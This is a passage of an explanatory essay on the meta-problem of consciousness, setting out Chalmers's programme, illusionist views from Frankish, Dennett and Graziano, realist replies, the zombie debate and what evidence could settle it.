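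Nobody has yet produced the complete physical explanation that the argument starts from, but Frankish notes that even many opponents of materialism expect one. Dualists who think that experience acts on the brain from outside physics can reject the first premise, though they may still face a similar problem. Some of them think that a non-physical consciousness collapses quantum states, with the probabilities physicists already know. Chalmers points out that one could then explain people's behaviour by saying that *something* collapses the states, without saying that it is conscious.

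The third premise is too strong. A physicist could explain why someone believes there is a table in the room by describing particles, light and neurons, without using the word "table". This wouldn't give us a reason to doubt that the table exists, because the particles make it up and cause the belief. In the villagers' case, no saucer is among the causes, however we describe them. The argument works only if experience is absent from the causes of people's judgements in the same way, and a complete physical explanation doesn't establish that. Materialists who think that an experience of red is a brain state will say that the explanation includes the experience under its neuroscientific name.

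The argument is strongest against dualists who think that experiences accompany brain activity without affecting it. It needs a further step to establish illusionism, since having no reason to believe in something doesn't prove that it doesn't exist.

### Chalmers's meta-problem programme

Chalmers thinks people on every side should try to explain these judgements, whatever they expect to follow from the explanation. Psychologists would study which judgements people make, neuroscientists would look for the mechanisms, and computer scientists would build systems that make similar judgements. He mainly wants to explain "problem intuitions", people's dispositions to judge that experience is specially puzzling, rather than remarks such as "my foot hurts". He sorts these intuitions into four main groups.

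| Kind of judgement | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Explanatory | Explaining everything a brain does wouldn't explain why it has experiences |
| Metaphysical | Experience isn't physical |
| About knowledge | Nobody can know what seeing red is like without having seen it |
| About possibility | Your red might look the way my green looks |

He treats the explanatory and metaphysical judgements as the most central.

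An explanation of the reports counts only if it is "topic-neutral", meaning that it doesn't use words such as "consciousness" or "experience". Otherwise one could say that people find consciousness puzzling because it is puzzling and they have noticed, and explaining a piece of behaviour would require solving the hard problem. Chalmers also rewords the judgements to be explained in topic-neutral terms. An example is "I have special first-hand knowledge of X, and X is hard to explain physically", a judgement that a zombie could presumably make too.

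He tests each proposed explanation by asking whether it would also make people puzzled about their beliefs. The belief that Rome is in Italy also has hidden workings, and people know they have it without inferring it from evidence and can think about it without knowing any neuroscience. Hardly anyone finds that belief puzzling, so none of the three proposed explanations (hidden workings, immediate knowledge and separate concepts) can be the whole explanation.

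Chalmers finds three further ideas promising. One, which the philosopher Derk Pereboom has developed, starts from colour. A visual system needs to track which surfaces affect it alike, but recording every comparison between them would be inefficient. It can instead give each surface a position on red-green, blue-yellow and brightness scales. Because these scales don't refer to wavelengths or anything else physical, colours seem to be simple qualities that surfaces just have. Introspection might label the brain's own states in the same way, so that they too seem to have simple qualities.

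The self-model could simplify relations in the same way. A long causal chain leads to a person seeing a tomato, but their self-model may represent only a single unanalysed relation of being aware of it. Finally, people have a sense of acquaintance with their pains but not with their beliefs about Rome, and Chalmers thinks this may make experience more puzzling than belief. He admits that his combined account is in some respects closer to a careful description of what needs explaining than to an explanation. That is particularly true of acquaintance, because he doesn't say what mechanism would give people this sense for pains but not for beliefs.

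Balog doubts that a topic-neutral explanation could succeed. She imagines someone who likes all carnations except bright red ones and who, when offered a red one, says, "I don't want this carnation in my house." The remark contains no colour word, but an explanation of it must mention red, since a pink carnation wouldn't have provoked it. Similarly, she argues, one can remove the word "experience" from people's judgements, but an explanation of them must still mention acquaintance, or it will wrongly predict that beliefs puzzle people too. She thinks nobody can describe acquaintance without using the concepts that Chalmers excludes.

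The carnation example supports only part of this argument. The explanation must cite whatever sets red carnations apart, but a chemist could cite the pigment without using a colour word. An explanation of people's puzzlement could likewise cite whatever physical difference there is between feeling a pain and holding a belief. Balog accepts that neuroscience could in principle explain the brain activity involved, but she replies that this would explain something other than a meaningful judgement. If so, her objection applies to physical explanations of any thought about experience, and it depends on the gap between physical and phenomenal concepts that she already accepts.

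The programme can raise doubts about particular theories even without a finished explanation. Chalmers argues that if a mechanism is the basis of consciousness, it should play a central part in producing people's judgements about consciousness. Otherwise the judgements would match the experiences only by coincidence. This is awkward for integrated information theory, because a computer simulation of a brain could make all the same reports with almost no integration, so integration seems to play no essential part in producing them. Chalmers thinks this gives some reason to doubt the theory but doesn't refute it.

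### Why a solution might leave the hard problem standing

Chalmers doesn't think that explaining the judgements would dissolve the hard problem, because the problem doesn't depend on most of them. Even if people are wrong to judge that experience is non-physical, simple or private, one could correct these mistakes and still ask why there is anything it is like to have a brain. Chalmers accepts some version of what he calls "weak illusionism", the view that experience exists but lacks some of the features it seems to have, since he thinks that people overestimate how much detail they see.

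Dissolving the hard problem requires strong illusionism, the view that there is nothing it is like to be a person. Frankish agrees, and he holds that view.

### The case for illusionism

If someone appears to bend spoons with their mind, one could accept the power and revise physics, explain it by known forces such as magnetism, or look for the trick. Frankish thinks researchers should look for the trick, and that they should do the same with phenomenal properties. He doesn't deny that people see tomatoes or that introspection responds to something real. On his view, when someone judges that they know what red is like, some physical property of their visual state has triggered the judgement, and their mistake is to represent this property as a qualitative feel. He calls physical properties that are misrepresented in this way "quasi-phenomenal".

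Daniel Dennett compares introspection to a computer screen. Someone can move a file by dragging a picture of a folder, though there is no folder inside the machine. The picture is useful because it hides what the machine is doing. Dennett thinks introspection represents brain activity in a similarly convenient way, which helps people influence their own minds without understanding them. He warns that the comparison fails in one respect, because there is no inner user watching a display. Many small processes react to the representations, and the illusion shows up in what the whole person judges and says. Chalmers thinks this describes the illusion well but gives little guidance about how the brain would produce it.

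The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey compares experience to the Penrose triangle, a drawing of a solid object that couldn't exist. Richard Gregory built a real object that looks like the triangle from only one angle. Humphrey suggests that introspection is like that angle, and that the same brain states look unremarkable from any other. He also suggests that the illusion is useful, because creatures that seem to themselves to have a magical inner life take more interest in staying alive. Realists, by contrast, often have trouble saying what a pure feel would be for.

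Frankish argues from cases like these that when something resists physical explanation, or appears only from one perspective, the simplest explanation is usually that it is an illusion. Dualists cite the same two features of experience as evidence that it isn't physical. Frankish thinks they support illusionism at least as well, provided that people could be wrong about having phenomenal properties at all. To show that they could, he imagines a creature whose states have phenomenal properties but whose brain doesn't represent them. It couldn't report its feelings, remember them or act on them. For feelings to affect a creature's thinking, then, its brain must represent them, and representations can be wrong. People can't independently check whether this representation is accurate, because they would have to use introspection to do it.

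This is a good argument that error is possible in principle, but it doesn't show how likely the error is. On that question, a realist will say that the presumption in favour of ordinary physics must be weighed against the strongest evidence anyone has.

In Frankish's view, people can keep talking about how things feel. A theatregoer who says that Lear's anguish was heartbreaking is talking about something, although nobody on the stage was in anguish. Frankish thinks talk about the quality of experience works in the same way, except that most people don't know that the qualities they describe are illusory. He allows that nature might have actually given experiences phenomenal properties. But he borrows a line from the magician James Randi to say that, if so, "she's doing it the hard way", because the illusion of them would be easier to produce.

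### Graziano's second gap

Most theorists of consciousness ask how the activity of neurons could produce a feeling. Graziano thinks they neglect the reverse question of how a feeling could affect neurons. It would have to affect them in a very specific pattern, or the person couldn't think or say that they have the feeling. Graziano argues that, just as the retina has cells that turn light into signals, the brain would need cells that turn feeling into signals, and nobody has found any.

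Graziano argues that the presence of something in a brain isn't enough to explain why its owner believes in it. Blood flows through Bob's brain, for example, but he can't detect it by introspection. So the obvious explanation, that Bob says he has experiences because he does have them, is incomplete.

Graziano adds that finding a route from feelings to neurons wouldn't show that Bob's description is accurate. Bob would still know his experience only through a simplified model, which might differ from the real thing as much as a paper map differs from New York. That seems right, and it means realists can't treat people's descriptions of their experiences as a reliable guide to what needs explaining.

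The demand for special cells is less convincing. Graziano insists that they would have to respond to the feeling itself and not to the physical process that gives rise to it. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the feeling is a further product of the process, but much less of a problem for a materialist who thinks the feeling *is* the process. A thermometer responds to the motion of molecules, and we don't need a second instrument to detect the heat itself. If a pain is a pattern of neural activity, it affects other neurons in the ordinary way. The materialist must still explain why introspection has access to this pattern and not to blood flow, but that is an easy problem in Chalmers's sense.

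Chalmers counts Graziano as a weak illusionist because Graziano thinks the brain's model represents something real. Graziano's view is closer to Frankish's than the labels suggest, since both think introspection misdescribes real physical states. Chalmers says that whether to call those states "consciousness" is at one level a verbal choice.

### The case for realism

John Searle argued that where consciousness is concerned, the appearance is the reality. A straight stick looks bent in water, and that look is an experience even though the stick isn't bent. According to this objection, if it seems to someone that they are having an experience of red, that seeming is already an experience, so illusionists presuppose the experience they deny.

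Frankish replies that "seeming" needn't be a feeling. On his account, someone seems to have an experience of red when their brain represents them as having one and they are ready to judge and act accordingly. Chalmers agrees that this is coherent. People who overestimate how much they see clearly at the edges of vision are making a false judgement, and they needn't also have an experience of clarity there. Illusionists extend this to every experience. So the objection shows how much illusionists have to explain by judgements alone, but not that illusionism contradicts itself.

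Chalmers argues that strong illusionism is false because it implies that nobody ever feels pain, and people sometimes do. He thinks illusionists shouldn't soften this implication by saying that people feel pain in some merely functional sense, because they reject the sense in which it seems obvious that people feel pain. Illusionists can reply that their theory predicts that people will find it obvious that they feel pain. Chalmers answers that his evidence is that people feel pain, not that he finds it obvious.

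Kammerer (2021), in *How can you be so sure?*, argues that defenders of this argument can't show that its premise is adequately supported without begging the question against illusionism. Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, similarly says that we need to explain what people call conscious experience, and that it is an open question whether this involves phenomenal properties or only an illusion of them. They are right that the argument gives an illusionist no reason to change their mind, but it doesn't follow that a realist should give up the premise. Someone with a toothache who is more certain of the pain than of any theory of introspection isn't reasoning badly by continuing to believe in the pain and rejecting the theory.

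Other realists think illusionists set too high a standard for what counts as experience. Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Inflate and Explode*, accuses them of assuming that consciousness must have some dubious property, such as being impossible to doubt or to reduce to anything else, and then denying that consciousness exists because nothing has that property. A realist can drop these requirements and still hold that people feel toothaches.

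Frankish asks what would be left of a feel if it weren't private, indescribable or intrinsic. He suspects that materialists who keep the word "feel" end up explaining only why people *judge* that their states have feels. Ben White answers for them in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier* that one can pick out a feeling by attending to it, as *that* sensation, and leave open what else is true of it. Frankish objects that people who do this disagree about what they have picked out. When they look at a tomato, some take the red to be a feature of their experience and others a feature of the tomato. White replies that two people can attend to the same thing and disagree about where it is.

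### Experience as the thing that runs the mechanism

Realists can also accept the whole explanation of people's reports and say that experience carries out the process it describes. One can explain how a calculator adds without mentioning silicon, although the silicon carries out the addition. Similarly, a self-model explanation would describe a structure, and experiences might be what has this structure in people. They would then cause the reports even though they don't appear in the explanation. Panpsychists could hold this view, and so could materialists who think that only biological processes can be conscious. Chalmers considers it the most promising view for realists.

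It has a weakness, which the calculator also illustrates. A calculator with different components would still display 95. Likewise, if something other than experience could run the same mechanism, the mechanism would still produce the insistence that experience exists, so it looks like luck that people's judgements about experience are true. Chalmers turns this worry into a second argument for illusionism, on the ground that so many judgements can't be correct by coincidence.

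Hedda Hassel Mørch argues that some experiences have their effects by their very nature, so that pain, for example, makes creatures avoid things because of how it feels. If only experiences could play their part in producing reports of experience, it wouldn't be luck that the reports are true. But that claim is hard to support, since engineers can apparently build anything with the right structure. White thinks realists need only the weaker claim that experience produces people's reports, even if something else would produce the same reports in a robot or an alien.

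Chalmers has also suggested that people are justified in believing they are in pain because they are acquainted with the pain, whatever caused the belief. If so, a causal explanation of the belief that leaves out experience can't undermine that justification. He adds that a belief about pain may partly consist of the pain, in which case explaining someone's words and dispositions would not be enough to explain the belief.

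Frankish objects that this certainty could never carry over to what a person thinks or says, because thought and speech depend on representations, which can go wrong. Acquaintance would therefore have no psychological effects. The realist can accept this and reply that acquaintance justifies beliefs without causing them. But then acquaintance might make it reasonable for someone to believe that they are in pain while something else caused the belief, and the realist would again have to explain why the two agree.

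### Where zombies divide the two sides

Chalmers's zombie twin, physically identical to him but without conscious experience, would write the same papers on the hard problem and make the same complaint that illusionists deny the obvious. If the physical explanation of people's reports is complete, it also explains the twin's. Those who accept that explanation agree about what a zombie would say and why, but disagree about whether zombies are possible and what would make their remarks true or false.

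| | Could there be a zombie? | "I am in pain", said by a person and by their physical duplicate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dualist | Yes | True of the person, but false of a duplicate that has no experiences |
| Materialist who accepts experience | No, although one can conceive of it | True of both, because the duplicate has the same brain state and so the same pain |
| Strong illusionist | People already are zombies in the technical sense | False of both if it attributes a phenomenal feel, true of both if it means the physical state |

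Frankish accepts that illusionists must say that people are zombies in the technical sense, but he rejects the usual picture of a zombie as having no inner life. A zombie has the same introspective mechanisms as a person, so its brain represents its own states as vivid and rich. He thinks people who imagine a zombie without an inner life are imagining a creature with different introspection. In his view, a person who understood all these mechanisms could no longer imagine them operating without an inner life. Nobody has reached that level of understanding, and Chalmers would predict the opposite.

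The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has used zombies to ridicule the view that experience has no effects. He argues that if this view is true, Chalmers's body writes philosophy for no valid reason, and what it writes happens to be right by "a separate and additional miracle". Galen Strawson finds it equally absurd to deny that experience exists, and has called the appearance of this denial the most remarkable episode in the history of human thought. Chalmers thinks neither side has yet satisfactorily answered the charge of absurdity.

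### Why this illusion would be harder to accept than others

In *Can you believe it?*, Kammerer argues that illusionists try to explain why people seem to be conscious but neglect to explain why people find it so hard to accept that this is an illusion. In *The illusion of conscious experience*, he contrasts this difficulty with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Anyone who measures the lines soon accepts that they are equal, even though they still look different.

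The difference goes beyond strength of conviction. Someone who looks at their own hands has an extremely strong tendency to believe that they have two, but can still easily imagine that they are hallucinating and have none. Most people can't form a clear idea of it seeming to them, from the inside, that they are having an experience of red when they are having no experience at all. Ordinary mistakes about experience are easier to imagine. A blindfolded student whose friends have told him that they are about to cut his throat may feel an icicle on his skin and briefly judge that he is in pain. His mistake is easy to imagine, but only because he is misjudging another experience, the feeling of cold.

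Kammerer argues that Graziano's and Pereboom's theories don't explain why people find it so hard to imagine that experience is an illusion. Both theories describe a built-in model that misrepresents the brain's states. Such a model would explain why the false belief persists, but visual illusions also persist, and people can easily imagine that those are false. Kammerer proposes that people's implicit theory of experience makes an appearance without an experience sound like a contradiction, which resembles the argument that Shlegeris built into his software agent. Chalmers objects that people resist the statement "nobody has any experiences" just as strongly, even though it doesn't mention appearances or illusions.

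Realists have a simpler explanation, that people can't imagine the illusion because there isn't one. But dualists who think zombies are possible need to explain more, because a zombie would find illusionism just as incredible despite having no experiences. Some physical mechanism must therefore produce the incredulity. So everyone who accepts that people's judgements have a complete physical explanation faces Kammerer's problem, and solving it would weaken that incredulity as evidence against illusionism.

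### Whether the explanation can choose between the sides

White thinks that work on the meta-problem won't make the hard problem any easier, because each side can explain the reports. Dualists can say that non-physical experiences help to produce them. Materialists who accept experience can say that experiences are among the physical states that produce the reports. Illusionists can say that the same states produce the reports and that no experiences exist. He argues that we would already have to know whether experiences exist and whether they are physical to decide which explanation is correct.

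This is persuasive about the evidence from reports, but scientists also have other ways to choose between theories. If a physical mechanism accounts for every report, explaining the reports doesn't require adding a non-physical experience, and scientists normally avoid unnecessary additions. White answers that reports aren't the only evidence for experience, since people can also introspect on their experiences. An illusionist will say that their theory already explains what people find when they do this. Whether the dualist's addition is unnecessary therefore depends on whether having an experience is itself evidence, beyond the judgement that one has it.

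Simplicity is less help in choosing between illusionists and materialists who accept that experience exists, because both believe in the same physical states. They disagree about whether those states fit what people mean by "pain" and "the look of red" closely enough to be called by those names. Evidence about the brain could inform that judgment but couldn't settle it.

### Evidence that could move either side

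Neuroscientists might discover that people's reports don't have a complete physical explanation. If cells in the speech system regularly fired in ways that no earlier physical event explained while people described their experiences, the argument from explained judgements would lose its first premise. This would strongly support dualists who think that experience acts on the brain. No finding so far suggests this, and it becomes less likely as researchers explain more of the mechanism.

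Studies of how widespread the intuitions are would help more in choosing between explanations. If puzzlement about experience were common only among people whose culture or language encourages it, a built-in self-model would be a poor explanation, and the influence of Descartes, which some theorists blame, would be a more plausible one. Realists who rely on what is obvious to everyone would also have to explain why some people don't find it obvious. If young children everywhere showed the same puzzlement, a built-in mechanism would be the more likely cause. Illusionists and realists could both accept that result, since people would say the same things whether they shared an illusion or a real experience.

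There is little evidence about ordinary people's intuitions about consciousness. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery found that ordinary people are much more willing to say that a robot sees red than that it feels pain. They concluded that most people have no single idea of experience that covers both, so the hard problem doesn't arise from common sense. Chalmers replies that "see" can mean only detecting something in everyday speech, whereas "pain" suggests a feeling. He thinks people may have ideas of particular feelings without a general idea of consciousness, and that this would be enough to raise many of the puzzles. In 2018 he knew of no experiments on whether ordinary people find zombies conceivable, or think that Jackson's Mary learns something when she leaves her room. He predicted that intuitions about Mary and about swapped colours would be especially robust.

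Professional philosophers disagree about zombies even after reflection. In a survey that Chalmers ran with David Bourget, 36% thought that zombies are conceivable but impossible, 16% that they are inconceivable and 23% that they are possible. (Chalmers's 2018 summary has "impossible" for the 23%, evidently by mistake.) The other 25% were undecided or gave another answer. The survey recorded considered opinions, so it doesn't show how many of the philosophers have an intuition that they have decided to reject.

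Experiments that change a person's self-model would be more informative. Suppose researchers briefly altered the model in volunteers, who then stopped finding experience mysterious but still said that their toothaches hurt. That would support the view, already held by weak illusionists and many materialists, that the mystery comes from the model. If the volunteers also denied that there was anything it was like to have a toothache, that would be the result strong illusionists predict. A realist could still say that the researchers had damaged the volunteers' ability to notice their pain without changing the pain. Later reports couldn't rule this out, because the volunteers' memories would depend on what their brains had recorded at the time.

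Chalmers thinks that explaining the reports isn't enough and that both illusionists and realists need major new ideas. Illusionists need to explain how having a mind without phenomenal consciousness could be like *this*, not only why people say it is. Realists need to show why the mechanism behind the reports is by its nature grounded in experience, so that the reports aren't true just by luck.
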